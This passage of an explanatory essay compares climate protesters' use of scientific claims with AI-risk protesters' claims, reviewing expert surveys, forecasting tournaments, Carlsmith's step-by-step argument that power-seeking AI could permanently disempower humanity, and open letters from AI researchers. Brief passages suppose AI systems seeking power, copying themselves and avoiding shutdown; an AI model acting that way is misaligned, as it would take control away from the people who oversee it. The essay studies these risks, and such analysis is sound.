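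After the line about twelve years, the launch statement claims that "scientists, economists and a rising tide of ordinary people" understand that societal collapse and mass death are inevitable without rapid action, and that human extinction is a real possibility. It names none of the scientists or economists. Yet the group weighed its lawbreaking against this claim, not against the IPCC's findings. Its call to the launch, Extinction Rebellion's *Rebellion against UK Government’s criminal inaction on climate breakdown*, promised traffic disruption and "symbolic criminal actions", which it described as minor inconveniences beside "the potential extinction we are facing". Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder, complained in the same documents that "the IPCC fails us". The group relied on the panel's authority for the deadline but treated its account of the danger as too weak.

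### Billions of deaths

In a BBC interview in August 2019, Roger Hallam, another co-founder, spoke of "the slaughter, death, and starvation of 6 billion people this century" and added, "that's what the science predicts". Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* collected replies from four scientists. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture, found it hard to see how deaths from hunger could exceed the low hundreds of millions even in the worst cases. Patrick Brown explained that people can arrive at much larger figures by misreading projected crop losses. Studies usually compare future harvests with what they would have been without climate change, so a projected 10% loss doesn't mean 10% less food than today. Ken Caldeira knew of no good peer-reviewed analysis that gave any substantial likelihood to six billion people starving.

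Peter Kalmus, a data scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, agreed that science doesn't predict six billion deaths. But he did not see how anyone could confidently rule them out, especially since climate change might lead to wars, including nuclear ones. He declined to rate the claim as true or false. His answer separates two claims that Hallam combined, that billions will die and that this can't be ruled out. The second is much easier to defend, but a protester can learn very little from it about how likely the deaths are.

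According to Extinction Rebellion's *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020), Hallam based the six billion figure on a Guardian interview with Johan Rockström, a leading researcher on climate tipping points. The newspaper had quoted Rockström as doubting that a world 4°C warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". He had actually said "eight billion people or maybe even half of that", and the Guardian corrected the quotation after Hallam's interview. Even the corrected remark is alarming, but it was one expert's judgement about how many people a much hotter planet could support, and Hallam had presented it as a forecast of deaths in this century.

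The group argued that the prospect was horrifying whether one billion or six billion people died. That is true, and Kerr thought even tens of millions of deaths deserved great moral urgency. But if a smaller number was reason enough to protest, Hallam gained little by claiming the larger one, and his colleagues had to defend it. On 9 October 2019 the broadcaster Andrew Neil asked Zion Lights, an Extinction Rebellion spokesperson, whether billions of people would die in the next few years. Lights conceded that scientists disputed the claim but couldn't name evidence for it. *Testing XR's claims* (2019), a University of Bath blog post, argued that Neil had the better of the exchange, though others found him bullying. Lights left the group the following year and became one of its critics.

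Hallam has since begun citing another figure, four billion deaths at 3°C of warming, which he attributes to the British insurance industry. He has named a new civil disobedience campaign after the figure. It comes from *Planetary Solvency*, a 2025 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), David Armstrong McKay, a climate scientist at the University of Sussex, traced it to an appendix that shows what a risk dashboard might look like. The appendix labels its figures illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario". One of the report's authors confirmed to Armstrong McKay that the death tolls were not based on any specific scientific analysis.

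The mistake was easy to make, since newspapers had reported the figures as if they were estimates. Hallam says that in a trial of Just Stop Oil activists, which ended in acquittal, the court treated four billion deaths at 3°C as an "agreed fact", meaning one that both sides accept without proof. If he is right, the jurors had no reason to suspect that the figure was hypothetical.

### "Deep Adaptation"

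Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria, went further than predicting a death toll. In *Deep adaptation* (Bendell, 2018), a paper he published through his own institute, he told readers to expect "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". The paper became popular in Extinction Rebellion, whose launch statement used a similar sequence. But the group thought collapse was inevitable *unless* governments acted quickly, whereas Bendell thought it was already too late.

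Some of the sharpest replies came from inside the movement. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) wrote *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* as members of both the scientific community and Extinction Rebellion or similar groups. They rejected the claim that runaway climate change had made collapse inevitable, calling it wrong and harmful to the cause. But they thought some form of societal collapse was plausible without enormous efforts to cut emissions, and that the crisis was already dire enough to justify "mass sustained nonviolent disruption".

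In *The worst argument to try to win* (2020), Bendell thanked Gavin Schmidt of NASA and Wolfgang Knorr of Lund University for commenting directly on his text, as he had asked his scientific critics to do. He objected more strongly to the essay by Nicholas and colleagues. In *Criticise Deep Adaptation*, published by openDemocracy, he counted 26 misrepresentations of his paper and pointed out that he had called work on cutting emissions "more critical than ever". He also said that scientists commonly question the IPCC's predictions. If they do, that is a reason for wider uncertainty, but it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable.

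### Do the assessments understate the danger?

The protesters' best reply is that the IPCC may lean toward caution. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with what later happened, and found that scientists had underestimated some important changes, such as sea level rise, more often than they had exaggerated them. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. Kalmus made a similar point about Hallam's claim, noting that models had tended to underestimate how fast ice sheets melt.

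Line-by-line approval by governments can have a similar effect. At the 2023 session on the Sixth Assessment's final summary, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out, according to a journalist cited in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. But that dispute was about blame, not how many people might die, and governments don't approve the full chapters line by line.

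*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp, Chi Xu and colleagues, argued that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. It found ample reason to suspect that famine, extreme weather, war and disease could together cause a global catastrophe, and it proposed an IPCC special report. Rockström was a co-author, as was Kristie Ebi, who had helped to draft both the 1.5°C summary and the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, so the complaint came partly from insiders. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in a letter that year that researchers had, if anything, relied too much on implausibly high emissions scenarios.

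This gives Hallam only limited support. If assessments tend to err on the mild side, a protester can reasonably expect the truth to be somewhat worse than the summary, but she can't work out how much worse. Past underestimates of sea level rise don't justify turning a projection of widespread poverty into a forecast of six billion deaths. And if nobody has studied the extreme cases properly, nobody is entitled to much confidence about them, including the people who call them inevitable.

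A protester who expects official bodies to understate the danger may also stop learning from them. In May 2026 The Times reported that experts had discarded the most extreme warming scenario, leaving a worst case of 3.5°C. Hallam replied in *Good News* (Hallam, 2026) that 3.5°C still meant billions of deaths, and that the report behind the story was not telling the truth about the science. He might be right about some details. But if he treats alarming reports as confirmation and reassuring ones as dishonest, no new report can lower his estimate.

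### Scientists who broke the law themselves

Many scientists rejected the protesters' numbers, but some of them supported the protests or took part. Nearly 100 academics published a letter in The Guardian backing Extinction Rebellion days before its launch, according to Sierra Club's *Climate Activists Are Rebelling. Are Politicians Finally Listening?*. Stuart Capstick, Aaron Thierry and colleagues (2022) defended lawbreaking by researchers in *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*, published in *Nature Climate Change*. They based their case on the 3.2°C of warming expected under existing policies, rather than on a forecast of extinction. They argued that the usual methods of informing governments had not worked, and that people would take the warnings more seriously if the scientists issuing them were willing to risk arrest. Their co-author Julia Steinberger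 was an IPCC lead author.

Members of Scientist Rebellion, a group that researchers founded in 2020, protested in many countries in April 2022. In Los Angeles, police arrested Kalmus after he chained himself to a door of a JPMorgan Chase building. Three years earlier he had refused to endorse Hallam's figure of six billion as a prediction, but he evidently still thought a blockade was justified. Scientist Rebellion's *The science* relies on research about tipping points, including a 2022 assessment led by Armstrong McKay, which found that the world may already have crossed five of them.

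The scientists' support is good evidence that someone can accept the mainstream findings and still think breaking the law is justified. It is weaker evidence that disruption works. Some of Capstick's co-authors had relevant knowledge because they study activism and public attitudes, but they were arguing their own case in a journal. Governments had approved the IPCC's account of the danger, but no comparable account of tactics such as blocking a bank.

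### How large is the contrast with AI?

AI protesters can cite letters and reports by experts, but no assessment of extinction risk has been through a process like the IPCC's, in which governments agree to the wording. Stop AI's estimate of more than 99% would count as "virtually certain" on the IPCC's scale. A panel that followed the IPCC's rules could not publish that figure, because it would first need high confidence, and experts disagree too widely for that. It would probably have to report low agreement and give no probability.

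On extinction and tactics, though, the climate protesters had little more official support than Stop AI. When Extinction Rebellion called its disruption minor beside possible extinction, it was relying on a forecast that no panel had endorsed, as were the people in Anthropic's doorway. Neither group had an official assessment showing that a blockade would help.

The climate protesters had a less disputed claim to fall back on. Nicholas and colleagues could give up the claim that collapse was inevitable and still point to harms that nearly every expert and government accepts. An AI protester who gives up the 99% estimate can still say that a much smaller chance of extinction is intolerable, but that smaller figure is also disputed.

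## How far apart are expert estimates of AI catastrophe, and how reliable are they?

In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, the median answer to a question about the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad was 10%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent track records put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. Some researchers who have worked at the leading AI companies say 50% or more. They answered different questions, which explains part of the gap, but a large part of it is real disagreement.

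### What researchers and forecasters say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It used answers from 1,580 of them, who replied around December 2024, and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median, or middle answer, was 10%, according to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A minority of very high answers raised the mean. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

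The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert estimate of the risk by 2100 was 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

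Two older studies help show how these figures have moved. In October 2023 AI Impacts asked an earlier group of researchers the same question about extinction or disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the tournament, which counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

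| Study and date of answers | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on its panel | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
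| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 12% for AI experts, 2.1% for superforecasters |

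The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents moves up one step. The mean doesn't have this problem.

### What the question includes

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Its results are therefore not extinction estimates in the sense used here. A researcher who answers 10% might put 9% on disempowerment and 1% on everyone dying. Definitions also mattered a lot in the tournament, where the same AI experts thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction.

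Some effects of wording are harder to defend. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some researchers a version of the question that named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. But losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. In another version AI Impacts limited the question to the next 100 years, and the median was 5%, the same as with no time limit (IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported both figures but wrongly called them means).

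Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year difference. If a small change in wording can shift an answer that much, a researcher's answer about extinction probably isn't a belief she had settled on before taking the survey.

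Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a more basic complaint, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Some evidence supports this. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. But someone can think AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry more day to day about fake videos. Answers to the open question show what is on people's minds, which is a poor guide to the probability they would give if they thought about it.

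The time limit also matters, and people often lose it when they repeat a figure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems' goals match human values), wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted him correctly, but the summary at the top gave the period as "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a higher figure of about 50% but no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

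The figure of 10% recurs in these estimates, but it refers to different outcomes and periods, so they agree less than they seem to. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction by about 2036 at 10% or more. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gives a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment at any time. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Hubinger is far more pessimistic than the other two.

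### Who answers

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied, and they may think differently from those who didn't. About half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The share among everyone invited could be as low as about 5%, if all the researchers who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, or as high as about 95%, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's large sample doesn't rule them out.

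The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk would be less likely to open a survey about it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This suggests that the mix of groups was roughly representative, but the check doesn't show whether the worried researchers within each group were more likely to reply.

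There may also be a bias in the other direction. The latest survey's organizers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Some of the most alarming estimates come from those companies. However, the employees who speak publicly are not a fair sample of their colleagues either. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and had published 12 by early autumn. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave at least 10% and called that an absurdly high number. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, concedes that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

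People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can differ even more from researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people surveyed before an event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the organisers had added a condition about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. But a protester who judges informed opinion by such events will probably think her own estimate is more typical than it is.

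It isn't obvious who should count as an expert. AI researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied how a technology could destroy a society. Superforecasters are practiced at estimating probabilities but may know little about AI. People who work on AI safety have thought hardest about extinction, but many chose that work because they were already worried. Each definition of an expert produces a different estimate, and no neutral authority can say which is correct.

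### Why informed people disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Many respondents didn't know the basic arguments about existential risk. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

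Field's finding may arise partly because people who find dangerous AI plausible have more reason to read about it, so it doesn't show that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments. The finding is still a good reason to give less weight to very low estimates from people who haven't looked at the case for high ones.

Even people who know the arguments well can end up far apart, because the case for extinction has several steps and disagreements multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke it down in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first published in 2021. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

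1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act powerfully in the world: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
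6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other figures but thinks steps 3 and 5 are each 80% likely would get about 21%, and someone who thinks they are each 10% likely would get about 0.3%. Disagreeing about these two steps, which nobody can currently measure, is enough to separate a worried AI researcher from a typical superforecaster. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

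The forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel disagreed in a similar way about a single step, whether governments would react in time. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to take protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This is a political question, and expertise in computer science doesn't help much with it.

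### Why nobody can check the estimates

A forecaster is *calibrated* if things happen about as often as she says they will. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, since one wet day can't show whether she was right to say 30%. The further a probability is from 50%, the more forecasts it takes. Telling a forecaster whose 1% forecasts come true 1% of the time from one whose 1% forecasts come true 3% of the time would take hundreds of them.

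Weather forecasters become well calibrated partly because they learn the next day whether they were right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within months or a few years. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, because it can happen only once and no one would be left to check the forecasts.

Survival is only weak evidence against moderate estimates of extinction risk. Suppose a person considers a 10% and a 1% chance of extinction in the next ten years equally plausible. If humanity survives the decade, she should still give almost 48% credence to the higher figure, because survival was likely either way. If her two figures had been 99% and 1%, survival should reduce her credence in the higher one to about 1%. So waiting can test an estimate of 99%, provided that the estimate has a date. Stop AI's published figure doesn't have one,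 so however many uneventful years pass, they can't count against it.

Very low estimates are also hard to test. A sceptic who says 0.1% will look right every year until a catastrophe happens, and so will someone who says 5%. Critics are right to doubt people who predicted the world would end by a date that has passed, but the world's survival so far doesn't show that the risk is small.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, told BBC Newsnight that it was not unreasonable to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at 10%. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

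### What happened when the two sides debated

If people disagreed mainly because they had heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023, as Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were concerned about extinction from AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated, and searched for evidence that might change their minds.

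Over two months, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'.

The researchers found that the participants mostly understood each other's positions. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most tasks by 2100, but they disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that predicting human extinction was an extraordinary claim, that societies usually change slowly, and that people would react to signs of danger. The concerned group thought that creating something smarter than humans was the extraordinary step, and that those who expected it to go well should have to explain why.

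The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this question would have closed only a small part of the gap. The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with estimates of about 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon a catastrophe could happen, and whether it would mean extinction or something short of it.

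The study was small, and the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so it shows little about whether people with milder views would converge. But it is good evidence that more discussion won't quickly settle the question among people who already know the arguments. Whether either group should have moved further is a separate question, which depends on how people should respond to informed disagreement.

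### Overconfidence in both directions

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked against events. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The superforecasters and AI experts had also given low probabilities to the scores that AI systems later reached on several standard tests.

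AI researchers have repeatedly moved their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task to earlier dates. In 2022 they expected an even chance of this by about 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, treats the shift between 2022 and 2023 as part of a broad move toward earlier dates.

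These mistakes weaken very low extinction estimates to the extent that those estimates relied on slow progress. The institute's 2026 panel gives a rough idea of how much. When its experts imagined rapid progress instead of slow progress, their median estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 rose fivefold, but only to 10%. The sceptics in the debate study already expected powerful AI this century, so learning that it will arrive sooner removes only some of their reasons for doubt.

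People worried about AI have been overconfident too. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ and train them. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both were leading experts who overestimated how fast their own field would progress.

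An estimate close to 0% or 100% needs especially strong support. Someone who says 99% is claiming that she would be wrong only once in a hundred equally confident judgements. The median sceptic in the debate study, at 0.12%, was claiming to be wrong about once in eight hundred. Most detailed predictions of disaster fail, so it makes sense for sceptics to start from a low number. But that argument works best for familiar kinds of disaster, and there is no long record of people building something smarter than themselves and surviving.

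### What the numbers can support

These studies don't give a single expert figure, but they do rule out some claims. About half of the researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so it is false that researchers dismiss the danger. It is also false that they expect extinction. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, so an estimate of more than 99% is higher than those of at least 95% of the researchers.

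In his own study, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys. A protester who asks several chatbots to estimate the risk may therefore get similar answers and mistake them for independent confirmation.

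The medians in the middle of the range, from about 2% to 10%, are too high to ignore for an event of this size, but they don't determine what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Only 9% chose a much slower pace, up from 5% the year before.

The imprecision matters most to a protester whose argument depends on a particular threshold. If she thinks a 10% chance of extinction would justify blocking a door but a 1% chance wouldn't, the surveys can't settle whether she should do it, because the estimate can fall above or below her threshold depending on reasonable choices about the wording, the time frame and whom to count as an expert.

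## Can expert statements stand in for a scientific assessment?

No official panel has estimated how likely AI is to kill everyone, so protesters cite letters, essays and remarks by people who build or study it. Kaufmyn, speaking from jail, claimed in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that technology executives know their work is "a risk to all of humanity". Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told the same programme that several of those executives had signed a warning about extinction.

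Expert statements are good evidence that well-informed people take the danger of AI catastrophe seriously. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because most of them use wording that avoids the question.

### What the signatories agreed on

The warning Leahy cited is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Altman, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also signed.

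The sentence gives no probability or date. People can agree that a risk deserves priority without thinking it probable, just as they insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% could both have signed honestly. A protester therefore can't use the signatures to show that her estimate is more accurate than a much lower one.

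In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support for it. According to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

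The Statement on Superintelligence comes closer to protesters' demands than any other document they can cite, although Stop AI wants a permanent ban and the statement allows for its ban to be lifted. Anyone could sign it, so the number of signatures measures support rather than expertise. And because the ban would last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, not knowing whether it is safe is reason enough to sign.

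On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei signed it, along with Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees warned that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that progress. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they did not mention extinction.

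The comments that some of them added show how much people who signed the same statement can disagree. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when it would be necessary to slow down. His colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race" that people can survive only by coordinating to slow it. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligences.

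A statement can attract more signatures by claiming less. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), signed by thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. The 2026 letter left extinction out and had about a hundred times as many signatories. Much else had changed by then, including the attitude of employers, but the wording probably helped. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its drafters were right not to spell out the full danger, because people could then sign without endorsing a particular view of it.

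Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the danger had been played down. He complained that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%-plus chance of destroying civilisation, and that if they disagreed this much about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. This is a good argument for caution, but in making it he concedes that the experts he has in mind don't agree on a figure anywhere near Stop AI's.

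In September some of the same people co-authored a longer work, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing speed. A paper is closer to a scientific assessment than a petition is, because readers can check its reasoning. But these authors speak for themselves and not for their field, and they framed the explosion in their title as a hypothetical, which is different from estimating whether it will happen.

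Nobody endorsed lawbreaking by signing these documents, and the July letter contains an argument that counts against some blockades. The employees wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic similarly predicted that a voluntary pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If so, protesters who shut one company's office would mostly help its rivals.

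A blockader who hopes to push governments to act can accept this, since the employees also want governments to act. She might add that the argument is convenient for the companies because it lets them describe the danger and carry on.

### Who signs and who doesn't

A petition records only the people who agreed, unlike a survey with a known list of invitees, which also shows how many declined to answer. On the evening the July letter came out, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn, as thezvi reported. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% overall.

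The other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. The letter had only just appeared, and the staff numbers presumably include people in sales and accounts. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so support may be higher among those who know the systems best. Others may have agreed but feared the consequences of signing. A GitHub user saved a copy of the list that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), when 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. More signatures would not necessarily show what the remaining staff think.

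Sceptics have less reason to organise, because people seldom campaign about a danger they don't believe in. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening human existence was "complete B.S." He and other prominent sceptics have not written a joint assessment explaining how confident they are and why. Someone who judges expert opinion by counting warnings will therefore overestimate how much experts agree with the warnings.

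Sceptics have also signed letters occasionally. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published one that called AI a force for good, not an existential threat. More than 1,300 people signed it, about as many as later signed "Pacing the Frontier". Neither total shows what share of experts holds either view, so the surveys, despite their faults, are more informative than the letters.

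### Warnings from people who profit

Kaufmyn's case against the executives relies on their own words. People usually have no reason to say something damaging about their own business unless they think it is true, so a company head who warns about AI seems more credible than a campaigner who does. American evidence law uses the same idea. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court hear certain out-of-court statements by a person who is unavailable to testify, if the statement was so contrary to her interests *when she made it* that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

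The "lights out" remark that Kaufmyn cited does not clearly meet that condition. Altman made it in a public interview in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He also described a best case so good that he found it hard to imagine, and he gave no odds for either outcome. Later that month Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, so the remark doesn't seem to have done him much harm. It shows that he considered the catastrophe possible, but Kaufmyn complains that the executives *know* the danger and carry on.

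In September 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is well above the median in the surveys of researchers but well below 99%, and things could go really badly without everyone dying.

Critics suspect that such warnings are advertising, since a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage without quick intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A writer for Quartz thought the essay also read as a "positioning statement". The suspicion grew in September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race, and was preparing to sell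 shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead may gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

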